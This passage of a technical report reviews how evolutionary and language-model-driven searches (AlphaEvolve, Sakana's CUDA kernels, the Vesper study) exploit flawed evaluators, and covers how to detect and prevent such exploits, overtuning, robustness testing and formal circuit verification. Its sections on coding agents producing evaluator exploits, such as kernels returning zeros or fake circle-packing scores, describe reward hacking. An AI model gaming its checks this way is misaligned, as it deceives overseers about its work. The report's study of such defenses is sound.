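In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a stricter study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the public benchmark that Sakana had used. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

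A correct evaluator could not have made up for these flaws because they were in the tasks. In some tasks, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. For example, a kernel can skip the calculation and return zeros if every correct output is closer to zero than the test's allowed error. Other tasks gave nearly the same output for any random input, so a kernel could ignore the input. The team's replacement benchmark tests each kernel with several kinds of input and starting values and measures its running time in more than one way.

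### What a mutation that understands code adds

Blind mutation is enough to find many exploits. A random edit could have deleted the five characters missing from the cache program, and GenProg emptied the sorted list without using a language model.

A language model can also write exploits that need several matching changes. For example, a list with a false length requires a new type, a new length function and code that returns an object of that type. If a random edit had one chance in 1,000 of getting each of these three parts right, it would get all three right once in a billion attempts. Building them one at a time would be no easier, because the first two parts don't raise the score by themselves. A language model has been trained on many examples of such code and can write all three parts in one edit.

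Coding agents can also run programs and read other files. If those files include the evaluator, an agent can look for a weakness in it directly, whereas blind search can only find one by chance.

A language model can follow instructions, so the prompt can state which parts of a program are off limits. Poudel and colleagues used a fairly small model without step-by-step reasoning. They expect stronger reasoning models to respect such limits more often, but they did not test this. In the only direct comparison in this report, from the Vesper study described below, the stronger model produced more exploits. Instructions may reduce exploits, but software that rejects forbidden edits is still needed.

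### Recognising an exploit

A sudden jump in the score is the most useful warning that a search is exploiting the scoring rule. On the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolutionary search raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. It had found a bug that stopped the game from moving on to the next level while still awarding points. Comparing the new top-scoring candidate with its parent usually narrows the cause of a jump to a few changes.

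A solution that looks too simple for its task is also worth checking. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its last choice. Presenting the objects in random order removed this shortcut.

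Some scores are impossible or nearly so, and it is worth working out the limit before the search begins. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing a kernel's speed with the hardware's theoretical limits. Suppose a processor can move 3 terabytes of data per second and a kernel has to move 6 gigabytes. The kernel needs at least 2 milliseconds, so a measured time of 0.1 milliseconds means it has not moved all the data. The cache programs came within 0.1 points of a score that should have been out of reach, although they did not break a limit.

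These signs justify an investigation but do not prove that anything is wrong. Babak Hodjat's team evolved rules for a multiplexer, a circuit that forwards one of several input signals, and got a solution with fewer rules than seemed necessary. The team suspected a bug and tested every possible case, but the solution passed them all. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

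Looking at the design itself is often the quickest check. Lehman and colleagues advise people who evolve designs in simulators to watch those designs regularly. A creature that scores well for speed may just be falling over, which is obvious in a video. The AlphaEvolve users had to assess programs of more than 1,000 lines, so they mostly examined pictures of the resulting mathematical objects instead of the code.

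### Preventing exploits

No single measure stops every kind of exploit, but the cases above suggest a workable order:

1. Before the search, list what every valid output must satisfy, such as its size, type and permitted range. Test these conditions before computing the score, and treat a failure as invalid.
2. Submit some deliberately bad candidates, such as one that returns nothing, one that returns its input unchanged and one that crashes. If any of them scores well, repair the evaluator.
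3. Run each candidate in a separate process that cannot write to the evaluator, the correct answers or the clock that measures its speed. Pass only plain data back to the evaluator.
4. Vary the order and content of the tests, so that a candidate cannot succeed by recognising them.
5. Have a person or a second program review any candidate with an unusually high score before it can become a parent.
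6. After finding an exploit, repair the evaluator and score the whole archive again, since the exploit may already have many descendants.

Reviewing candidates before selection matters because an exploit can displace sound designs, as it did in the long cache run. A later review can still recover sound designs if the search has kept its other candidates. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applied such a review to the archive of kernels that Sakana had released. For each of 59 problems, a reviewer checked the kernels that had passed the tests, starting with the fastest, until one was accepted or none remained. The reviewer rejected any kernel judged to be gaming the benchmark or merely calling PyTorch.

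Language models can do some of the reviewing, but they make mistakes. In the September study by Sakana, three specialised reviewers each checked kernels for a different kind of fault before any hardware test. Their accuracy was 82% for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for wrong numerical results, on sets of 30 kernels where about half were faulty and guessing would score 50%. Such reviewers save time by removing many bad candidates before the hardware tests, but those tests are still necessary.

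Before a search starts, AlphaEvolve's interface uses a language model to check the experiment's design for weaknesses that have previously led to exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues found this helpful, but new exploits were still common during the search.

### What hack detection achieved in Vesper

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used a system called Vesper to test reviewing programs before selection. Coding agents wrote programs for the 26-circle packing puzzle, where the score is the sum of the radii. After a program was scored, a second agent read the code and decided whether it solved the puzzle or exploited the evaluator. Rejected programs could not become parents.

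The agents ran on either GPT-5.2-Codex or the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, and the reviewer always used the weaker model. In half of the conditions, the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. Each search had 40 million tokens, including those for the reviews. The table gives the average number of programs in two runs and the best valid score from either:

| Model | Database | Review | Programs | Rejected as exploits | Best valid score |
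|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

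The stronger model produced exploits in both conditions with review, and the weaker one produced none that the reviewer noticed. The weaker model wrote fewer programs, but at a rate of 7.8%, its 101 programs would have included about eight exploits. This suggests that exploits become more common as models improve, although the evidence comes from two models on one puzzle.

In the experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, review never raised the best valid score, and in three of the four comparisons the score was lower with it. These results do not support their conclusion that review improved the search with the stronger model. The reviews used up tokens, so the searches produced fewer programs. With only two runs per condition, chance may also explain some of the differences.

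In the searches without review, the researchers simply discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best one. A short calculation shows that this is safe. The circles do not overlap and the square has an area of 1, so their areas cannot add up to more than 1:

π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1

For any 26 numbers, the square of their sum is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. The sum of the radii therefore cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. In the searches with the stronger model, the exploits scored above 10 billion, so the cut-off caught them without using any tokens.

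A cut-off cannot catch an exploit with a believable score, such as 2.64 from circles that overlap slightly, and many problems have no known limit as tight as this one. A second reviewer is more useful in these cases. The Vesper results do not show how well a reviewer would do, because the study does not measure how many exploits its reviewer missed or how many sound programs it rejected.

### The limits of repairing one loophole at a time

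When researchers remove one exploit, the search often finds another. Peter Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. The search produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled over head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which earned nearly ten times the score of earlier jumps.

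William Punch worked with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' model of the forces allowed. They corrected the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

The KernelBench developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab report that new exploits appear after they fix the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. One reason is that each fix removes only the exploits people have recognised. Finding no obvious exploits after several fixes is therefore weak evidence that none remain.

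Ofria's last repair worked better than his earlier ones because it measured how fast the organisms replicated in the environment where they lived, rather than in a separate test, so they gained nothing by behaving differently when tested. Measuring the desired result directly removes a whole class of exploits, but for most engineering problems it is slower and more expensive than a simulation or a short test.

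## Making an evolved design work outside its test conditions

A design that exploits no loophole can still perform worse in use than it did in the search. The search scored it on a particular set of data and random numbers, or on one chip in one laboratory. Part of the winner's score may be luck that won't repeat when the design is measured again. Another part may be a real advantage that depends on the test conditions.

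### The lucky winner

As in the Gemini probe search, a model's score depends partly on the training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Suppose a search tries 100 equally good settings, and the seed shifts each score with a standard deviation of s. The search returns the setting with the best score, and the best of 100 draws from a bell-shaped distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean. If s is 0.001 bits per byte, the winner looks about 0.0025 bits per byte better than it is. That is more than the 0.0017 difference between the average results of TPE and CMA-ES on the small language model.

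Real settings are not all equally good, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that separates the two parts. If the true quality of the candidates has a standard deviation of d, the winner's score overstates its quality on average by

κ · s² / √(s² + d²)

where κ is the expected maximum of as many standard bell-shaped draws as there are candidates. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.5 for 100. If s and d are both 0.001, the best of 100 settings appears about 0.0035 better than the average setting, and half of that lead is real.

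Luck also affects searches that test one change at a time and keep it if the score improves. If a change makes a model worse by one standard deviation of the noise, the search will still accept it about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will look like an improvement of about half a standard deviation on average.

A lucky seed can help a user who keeps the trained model, since its weights may really be better than those from other seeds, but the benefit is lost if the user keeps only the settings and trains a new model. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the loss on test data by 0.008 on average, though the median reduction was only 0.003. The best design and a simple linear one differed by 0.039, so choosing a good design mattered far more than choosing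 a good seed.

### Overfitting the validation data

Even with new seeds, a setting may score well by luck, because the validation data are a limited sample and the setting may suit that sample better than it suits other data. The search tests every candidate on the same sample, so a long search has many chances to find such a setting.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this harms the final choice. They reanalysed seven public collections of hyperparameter searches, which record each setting's error on both validation and test data. At any point in a search, the leader is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning occurs if the current leader has a higher test error than an earlier leader. To compare different tasks, they divide the loss by the largest improvement that any leader had achieved over the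 first setting:

relative overtuning = (test error of the final leader − lowest test error of any leader) / (test error of the first setting − lowest test error of any leader)

Suppose the first setting has a test error of 20% and a later leader reaches 15%. If the search ends with a leader at 16%, relative overtuning is 1/5, or 0.2. If it ends with one at 21%, relative overtuning is 6/5, or 1.2, and the user would have done better without any tuning.

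About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, and in 70% the value was below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, meaning the search ended with a worse setting than it started with. These percentages leave out searches that never improved the test result by more than 0.001. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had some in more than half of their searches.

Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each to find out what makes overtuning more likely. The odds of overtuning fell by almost half with 5,000 examples instead of 500. Flexible models were much more prone to it than a simple linear one. Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect levelled off.

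Better validation also helped. The simplest method holds back one fifth of the data for validation. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and trains five models, each validated on a different part left out of its training. Repeating this with five different divisions cut the odds of overtuning by about 38% compared with a single held-back part. But it requires 25 training runs per setting instead of one, so a search of 500 settings needs 12,500 runs. That is practical for small tables of data, where overtuning is most common, but rarely for large neural networks.

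Very small validation sets can make reported progress almost meaningless. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a new version only if the model answered more questions correctly with it. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, its score on 16 questions has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with under 3 points on 256 questions. When every round reused the same 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than the models' accuracy on 600 fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

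A larger validation set produced a better final instruction on a question-classification task, but not on school mathematics. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably beat simply keeping whatever scored higher. An inflated score is therefore a reason to distrust the reported gain, but the selected instruction may still be a reasonable choice.

### Retesting the finalists

The quickest way to guard against a lucky seed is to rerun the best few settings. Suppose the five best of the 100 equal settings each get five new runs. The average of five runs has a standard deviation of 0.001/√5, or about 0.00045, and the best of five such averages looks only about 0.0005 too good. The new averages must exclude the original scores, because selection has already biased them. At five minutes per run, the 25 extra runs take about two hours, compared with more than eight hours for the original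 search.

One extra run per finalist is often too few. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) used five training seeds to compare settings chosen by an ordinary validation score with those chosen by two experimental rules. Among tasks where a rule and the validation score chose different settings, the better setting depended on the seed in 10 of 12 tasks for one rule and 11 of 14 for the other.

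For large models, even a few repeat runs may take too much computing. *SPICE* (2026), a study of language-model pretraining, used one seed per configuration and spent the computing on tuning instead. It cites a similar study in which the standard deviation across four seeds was at most 0.011, and it rounds its own losses to two decimal places. Using one seed is sensible when differences are large, but a lead of 0.01 from single runs could easily be chance.

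Rerunning the finalists on the same validation data does not remove any overfitting to those data, so the final score should come from a test set that the search never used. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The report should give the spread as well as the average, because readers need both to judge whether a gain is reliable.

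A test set stays untouched only if nobody uses it to choose a design. If an engineer compares ten finalists on it and keeps the best, it has become another validation set, and the winner's score is again too high. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 data sets in which setting aside a third portion of data to choose among the finalists made the final models worse, because it left less data for the search.

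### Scoring a circuit under many conditions

Thompson proposed scoring each candidate circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, because repeating a measurement on one chip at one temperature cannot show whether the circuit depends on that chip or temperature. The chips would come from separate batches to make them as different as possible, and the supply voltage would also vary.

A candidate that relied on one chip's peculiarity would then do well in only a tenth of its tests, while one that worked everywhere would get the full score. Thompson hoped this would make general circuits easier to evolve than specialised ones. He called success "not certain", because no search could try every combination of conditions.

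Whitley and colleagues report that Thompson later built the apparatus, which he called the Evolvatron. According to Gordon and Bentley in *On Evolvable Hardware*, he first defined an operational envelope, the range of conditions in which the circuit should work. It covered temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. He then further evolved the final population from the tone-detector experiment on five FPGAs held at the limits of this envelope. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

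This evidence is encouraging but limited. It shows that a search can make a population adapted to one chip more robust, but "some robustness" does not guarantee that every chip will work throughout the operating envelope.

Sampling worked much less well when the conditions were a digital circuit's inputs. Gordon and Bentley describe how Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers by testing candidates on only some of the 64 possible input combinations. The resulting circuits did not multiply correctly in general, even when each generation was tested on a new random selection. Some circuits evolved to compute square roots were acceptable if the missing cases affected only the least significant digits.

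The difference is probably in how well one test result predicts another. A circuit that works at 20 °C and 40 °C will often work at 30 °C, because its delays change gradually with temperature. A multiplier that gives the right answer for 5 × 6 can still be wrong for 5 × 7. It is therefore reasonable to test only a sample of temperatures and voltages, but a digital circuit needs to be checked on every input.

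### Mixing simulation and hardware

A simulator and a real chip can also serve as two test conditions. Circuits evolved in only one often fail in the other. Gordon and Bentley write that Koza's group could not build many of its simulated analog circuits, partly because simulators often allow extremely high currents. The simulations also assumed a temperature of exactly 27 °C, so the search did not favour circuits that would work at other temperatures.

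Adrian Stoica and his colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had the opposite problem: their transistor circuits worked on the chip but not always in simulation. They solved it with mixtrinsic evolution, which scores some of each generation's candidates in a simulator and the rest on hardware. A circuit that depends on a simulator's error may score well in one generation, but its descendants will score badly whenever they are tested on the chip. Over many generations, selection favours designs that work in both.

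Agreement between the simulator and the chip is useful because engineers can inspect the circuit in simulation and have some reason to expect the chip to behave the same way. But requiring this agreement prevents the search from using physical effects that the simulator leaves out. Stoica's group also suggested finding those effects by doing the reverse and rewarding circuits that behave differently in simulation and on the chip.

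### Robot controllers on a transistor array

Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, ran candidate circuits on a real chip with 256 programmable transistors but simulated the robot that the circuits controlled. The chip received simulated sensor readings, and its output voltages drove simulated motors. The circuits evolved first to avoid obstacles, then to find a coloured target on a wall, and finally to find it in a maze where it was out of sight from more than half of the arena.

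The simulator was deliberately unreliable. It added noise to the sensors and motors at levels measured on the real robot. For each view, it chose at random between two versions of a photograph taken from a nearby point. The obstacles moved by up to 3 cm from one test to the next and varied in colour.

Most candidates had six trials from random starting positions. A plain average would let a controller make up for one disastrous trial with five good ones, so Garvie and colleagues gave worse trials more weight:

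F = (1·f₁ + 2·f₂ + … + 6·f₆) / 21

Here f₁ is the best of the six scores and f₆ the worst. A controller that scores 1 five times and 0.1 once has a plain average of 0.85 but a weighted score of 0.74. One that scores 0.8 every time gets 0.8 on both measures, so the weighted score ranks it first.

The researchers also guarded against candidates that scored well by luck. All candidates in a generation faced the same starting positions and simulated noise, so none could win by drawing easier trials. They counted a run as successful only if a high-scoring controller remained the best for 30 generations, with new tests in each.

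Early transfers to the real robot exposed three faults that the simulator lacked. The front distance sensor gave extremely low readings, the video arrived 0.6 seconds late, and the wheels did not turn at low motor settings. The team added these faults to the simulator and repeated the evolution. In ten trials on the real robot, one controller for each task then scored between 93% and 96% of its simulated average. These are good results, but the corrections were based on the same robot, so the trials do not show how well the controllers would transfer to another one.

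A separate experiment tested whether a circuit would still work on another part of the chip. In ten runs, the researchers evolved obstacle-avoiding controllers on the top half only. All ten worked there but failed on the bottom half, where a typical controller made the robot spin. The team then repeated the runs, placing the circuit in the top or bottom half at random for each trial. All ten new controllers worked in both halves.

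Garvie and colleagues believe that the same approach would work across different chips, but they had only one. The search had also scored designs on both halves, so the test is like measuring a model on its own validation data. A stronger test, which the researchers recommend, would use a chip that played no part in the search.

### The price of robustness

Each added condition multiplies the number of possible tests. Ten chips, three temperatures and three voltages give 90 combinations. At five seconds per test, testing 250,000 candidates in every combination would take about three and a half years on one test bench, or 130 days with the ten chips running in parallel. Thompson's plan avoided this by giving each chip its own conditions. A generation would take no longer than before, but most combinations would remain untested.

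The search may also need more generations. Garvie's controllers took about 300 generations to work on one half of the chip and about 500 to work on both. With 30 candidates per generation and six trials per candidate, the total rose from 54,000 trials to 90,000. Running extra tests only where they are needed can reduce the total. When the same team evolved circuits to recognise spoken words, it tested each candidate at least three times and continued until the candidate's average score was known to within about 5%, up to a limit of 25 tests.

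A robust circuit may be less efficient, because it cannot rely on properties that differ between chips. Conventional chips lose speed in a similar way, since their clocks must be slow enough for the slowest permitted chip under the worst permitted conditions. Whitley and colleagues consider it wasteful to ignore a chip's individual imperfections if evolution could use them. The loss depends on the task, and Garvie's two-half controller behaved much like the successful controllers that had used the whole chip.

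Evolving a separate design for each situation avoids some of this loss. Gordon and Bentley describe mobile phone filters that an evolutionary search adjusts individually after manufacture, which allows cheaper components and saves chips that would otherwise fail. For wide temperature ranges, a NASA project described in Tech Briefs proposed using several circuits, each covering part of the range. An AND gate evolved at 27 °C produced a false response that grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C, so the engineers evolved another gate for 180 °C. Using several circuits this way requires a reconfigurable chip and a reliable way to decide when to switch.

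Evolution may make a design robust to some faults without extra work. Selection tends to favour designs whose close relatives also score well, because more of their offspring survive mutation. If a hardware fault has the same effect as a mutation, such as one memory bit stuck at 0 or 1, the design is likely to tolerate it. Gordon and Bentley report that a robot controller evolved by Thompson was quite robust to such faults, although he had no comparable controllers designed by other means. This effect does not protect against faults unlike mutations, such as a temperature change that affects every component at once.

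### Conditions that nobody varied

Varied tests, like Layzell's precaution against mains hum, cover only the conditions somebody thought of. Garvie and colleagues anticipated one problem and hid everything above the arena walls from the simulated camera, because a controller might otherwise have steered by a lamp or a piece of furniture that someone could later move.

The researchers did not foresee another problem, which appeared in early experiments on word recognition. Some circuits scored better after repeated tests, probably because electric charge built up in the chip. These circuits spread through the population and scores rose, until a new candidate happened to discharge the chip and scores suddenly fell. They had varied the order of the words and the gaps between them, but not the chip's state at the start of each test. Loading random configurations between tests solved the problem.

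Engineers can look for such dependencies by holding some conditions out of the search, like a test set. These might include a chip from another batch, a temperature between two that the search used, and a temperature slightly outside the search's range. If the design fails under any of them, the search conditions were not varied enough. Success is less conclusive, because the held-out tests may share an unnoticed condition with the search. For example, testing Layzell's NOT gate on a new chip at the same bench would not have revealed that it needed the oscilloscope, because the oscilloscope would have been connected to that chip too.

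## Checking a finished design

Tests under varied conditions always leave some conditions untried. For many digital circuits, however, engineers can check every combination of inputs. If there are few inputs, they can test each combination, and if there are many, a program can often prove that none gives a wrong output. Neither method works for an evolved circuit that does not behave as digital logic, so engineers have to study it by experiment.

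### Testing every input

A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible input pairs (2⁸ × 2⁸). Testing them all shows whether the logic is right, and at a billion tests a second it takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A 32-bit multiplier has 2⁶⁴ pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at the same rate would take about 585 years. *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware* (Vasicek and Sekanina, 2011) describes how an ordinary 64-bit processor can simulate 64 input combinations at once, which would reduce the time to about nine years.

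During a search, testing becomes impractical at much smaller circuit sizes, because the evaluator has to check every candidate. A 16-bit multiplier has 4.3 billion input pairs, which take about four seconds to test at the same speed, so testing 300,000 candidates would take 15 days. In *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits*, Češka, Matyáš and colleagues (2020) describe searches of this size as normal and put the practical limit for testing every input at 12-bit numbers.

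Random tests take less computation but can miss rare errors. Suppose a 32-bit multiplier is wrong for one input pair in a billion. It then fails on 18 billion pairs, yet a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding one.

In *Cartesian GP in Optimization of Combinational Circuits with Hundreds of Inputs*, Vasicek (2015) measured how often faulty circuits pass tests on random inputs. He mutated 100 benchmark circuits and tried up to 2,048 random inputs on each mutant. For most circuits, the tests caught more than 90% of the faulty mutants, but for five circuits, more than half of the faulty mutants passed. Vasicek suspects that the many gates in these circuits can hide a fault before it reaches an output.

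On average, about one mutant in 200 still computed the right function. If that rate also held for the five difficult circuits, 1,000 mutants would include 5 correct ones and 995 faulty ones, and about 500 of the faulty ones would pass all 2,048 tests. About 99% of the mutants that passed would therefore be faulty.

Some recent systems give a language model feedback from tests of this kind. In *Alpha-RTL* (2026), the model rewrites circuits in Verilog, a standard language for describing hardware, to reduce the product of their area, delay and power. The feedback shows whether an earlier attempt passed a syntax check and a functional test. Passing the functional test shows only that the circuit works on the tested inputs.

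### Proving that two circuits are equivalent

Equivalence checking proves that two digital circuits give the same output for every input. It needs a reference circuit that engineers already trust. The version that Vasicek and Sekanina use is for circuits without memory or feedback, whose outputs depend only on their present inputs. It works as follows:

1. Connect the reference and the candidate to the same inputs.
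2. Join each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 if they differ.
3. Combine the XOR gates with an OR gate, so that a single output is 1 if any pair differs. Engineers call this arrangement a miter.
4. Translate the miter into a list of logical conditions and add the condition that its output is 1.
5. Ask a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying such a list, for a solution. Any solution is an input on which the circuits differ. If the solver proves that there is none, the circuits are equivalent.

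The translation treats each gate separately. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output y, the conditions are:

- y is 1, or a is 0, or b is 0
- y is 0, or a is 1
- y is 0, or b is 1

All three hold only if y is the correct output for a and b. The list therefore grows in proportion to the number of gates, whereas a table of all input combinations doubles in length with every added input.

For example, suppose the reference is a single XOR gate with inputs a and b. The candidate computes p = a OR b and q = a NAND b, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and outputs p AND q. Suppose the two circuits differ on some input. If the candidate outputs 1 and the reference outputs 0, then p and q are both 1, so exactly one input is 1 and the reference must output 1. If the reference outputs 1 and the candidate outputs 0, then exactly one input is 1, so p and q are both 1 and the candidate must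 output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the circuits are equivalent. If a mutation removed q and left only a OR b, the solver would return a = 1, b = 1 as a counterexample.

A solver similarly assumes a value, follows the consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. This saves no work over testing all four input combinations of a two-input circuit, but in a large circuit a single contradiction can rule out millions of combinations.

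Vasicek and Sekanina compared the two approaches on parity circuits, which report whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. The testing program stopped at the first wrong answer. The table gives the average time per candidate:

| Inputs | Gates in the starting circuit | Testing | Equivalence checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69 | 0.04 ms | 0.35 ms |
| 20 | 125 | 5.2 ms | 0.78 ms |
| 24 | 145 | 139 ms | 0.90 ms |
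| 32 | 215 | 57 s (extrapolated) | 1.35 ms |

### Equivalence checking inside the search

These times are short enough for the solver to check every candidate. Vasicek and Sekanina start from a correct circuit made by conventional design software and search for a smaller one. A candidate that computes a different function from the reference circuit gets the worst possible score, and any other candidate is scored by its number of gates. The search also keeps its best candidate, so it always has a correct circuit. The solver checks only the outputs that the latest mutation could have affected. This and a simpler treatment of NOT gates made checks 1.4 to 3.4 times as fast.

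The paper tests the method on 11 benchmark circuits with 22 to 128 inputs. After 12 hours, the best runs had removed between 17% and 58% of the gates. These results average about 33%, but the paper's abstract gives 37.8%.

Vasicek's later version runs a few random tests first and calls the solver only for candidates that pass. In 15 minutes per circuit, it removed an average of 34% of the gates from his 100 benchmark circuits, the most complex of which had 2,176 inputs and 16,158 gates.

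The proof shows that the new circuit is correct, but a smaller one may still exist. After 12 hours, the search had reduced a parity circuit with 38 inputs from 247 gates to 177, while the smallest possible version has 148.

Some circuits remain difficult to check. Vasicek and Sekanina warn that a solver can take a very long time on multipliers, because the number of cases it has to explore rises steeply with input size. Researchers used to assume that the hardest problems of this kind must take exponential time. This assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is about 3-SAT problems, in which each condition has at most three parts, like the conditions for the AND gate.

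An algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026 refutes the exponential time hypothesis, because its running time grows more slowly than exponentially. A computer check of the proof confirmed a slightly weaker time limit than the paper's, which Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* says is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic's AI found a nearly identical proof on the same day as OpenAI's, and that the result has little practical effect on everyday computing for now. Engineers who check circuits therefore still depend on how well existing solvers handle their particular design.

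### Approximate circuits with proven error bounds

Image processing and neural networks can often tolerate small arithmetic errors. An approximate circuit exploits this by giving slightly wrong answers in return for a smaller area or lower power consumption. It is not equivalent to the exact circuit, but a solver can still prove that its error never exceeds a limit. Češka and colleagues define the worst-case error as

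error = max |G(x) − C(x)| / (2ᵐ − 1)

where G(x) is the exact circuit's output for input x, C(x) is the candidate's, m is the number of output bits, and the maximum covers all inputs. Their miter subtracts one output from the other and compares the size of the difference with the limit. The solver then looks for an input that exceeds it.

An 8-bit multiplier has a 16-bit output, so a limit of 0.1% of the output range allows an error of up to 65. This hardly matters for 200 × 200 = 40,000, but the circuit could also return 80 for 3 × 5. If small products matter, the engineer has to specify a different limit, such as one relative to the correct answer, because the solver does not check whether the limit suits the application.

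Checking times vary greatly even between similar candidates. Češka and colleagues found that the solver could check some 16-bit multipliers in under a second but took several minutes on close relatives. The offspring of a candidate that is slow to check tend to be slow to check as well, so one such parent can stall the whole search. Češka and colleagues therefore limit how often the solver may backtrack and reject any candidate that it cannot prove acceptable within the limit.

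This rule discards some good circuits, but it never accepts one that breaks the error bound. It also favours circuits that are easy to verify. The limit automatically falls while the search is finding improvements, so that more candidates can be tried, and rises when progress stalls, so that the search can include circuits that take longer to verify.

Earlier methods with formal guarantees had not gone beyond 12-bit multipliers and 16-bit adders. Češka and colleagues produced approximate 32-bit multipliers and 24-bit dividers with proven bounds.

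A solver of this kind returns only yes or no, which is enough to check a worst-case limit. To calculate an average error, engineers can use a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a circuit's whole function and lets them count the inputs that cause errors. *Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing* (2021) explains that these diagrams work for adders but become far too large for multipliers. Engineers have used evolved approximate adders in experimental hardware for HEVC, a video-compression standard.

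### The TPU circuit

The best-known recent case of an evolved digital circuit is AlphaEvolve's work on Google's TPU chips. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve's work on an arithmetic circuit in the part of the chip that multiplies matrices. The aim was to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing its function. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple change to the Verilog code that removed unnecessary bits.

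A bit is unnecessary if it can never affect the result. For example, the product of two 4-bit numbers is at most 15 × 15 = 225, which fits into eight bits. If a circuit reserves nine bits for it, the wire for the highest bit always carries 0.

The TPU's designers confirmed that the change was correct. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that such a proposal must pass "robust verification methods", without naming them. Equivalence checking would suit this kind of change because the original circuit can serve as the reference, but Google has not said whether it used this method.

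Google then included the change in an upcoming TPU. The software that later turns Verilog into gates had independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have left out the bits anyway. AlphaEvolve's contribution was to make the change earlier, in code that engineers could read and review.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, and Jeff Dean wrote of the "counterintuitive" circuit that had gone into the next generation's silicon. Google has not published the circuit, its function, the savings in area or power, or how engineers verified it, or said whether it is the circuit from 2025. The 2025 change removed unused bits, which hardly sounds counterintuitive, and this suggests that the two circuits are different. The announcement is good evidence that Google trusted the design enough to manufacture it,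 but nobody outside the company can check the design or judge how unusual it is.

Google has described its checks on evolved software in more detail. When AlphaEvolve rewrote compiler-generated code for part of a language model, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up programs that calculate with encrypted data. For one of the two encryption schemes, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate and compared the decrypted result with the right answer. A programmer reviews the best program before it goes into use. Gorantala and colleagues would like to replace the review with an automatic equivalence check but call this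 an unsolved research problem.

Such a check would also need the right assumptions. One of AlphaEvolve's changes to these programs removed a conversion to 8-bit numbers, which was safe because the values always lay between 0 and 255. A checker that was not given this range might have rejected the change.

### What a proof leaves out

An equivalence proof compares a model of the new circuit with a model of the reference. If the reference contains a mistake, an equivalent circuit contains it too.

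The models also treat every signal as 0 or 1 and ignore delays, so two circuits that are equivalent in the model can differ in speed or in the brief false pulses they produce. Engineers have to check separately that all signals settle before the next clock tick. They also have to test the manufactured chips, because a proof about the design cannot rule out a broken wire.

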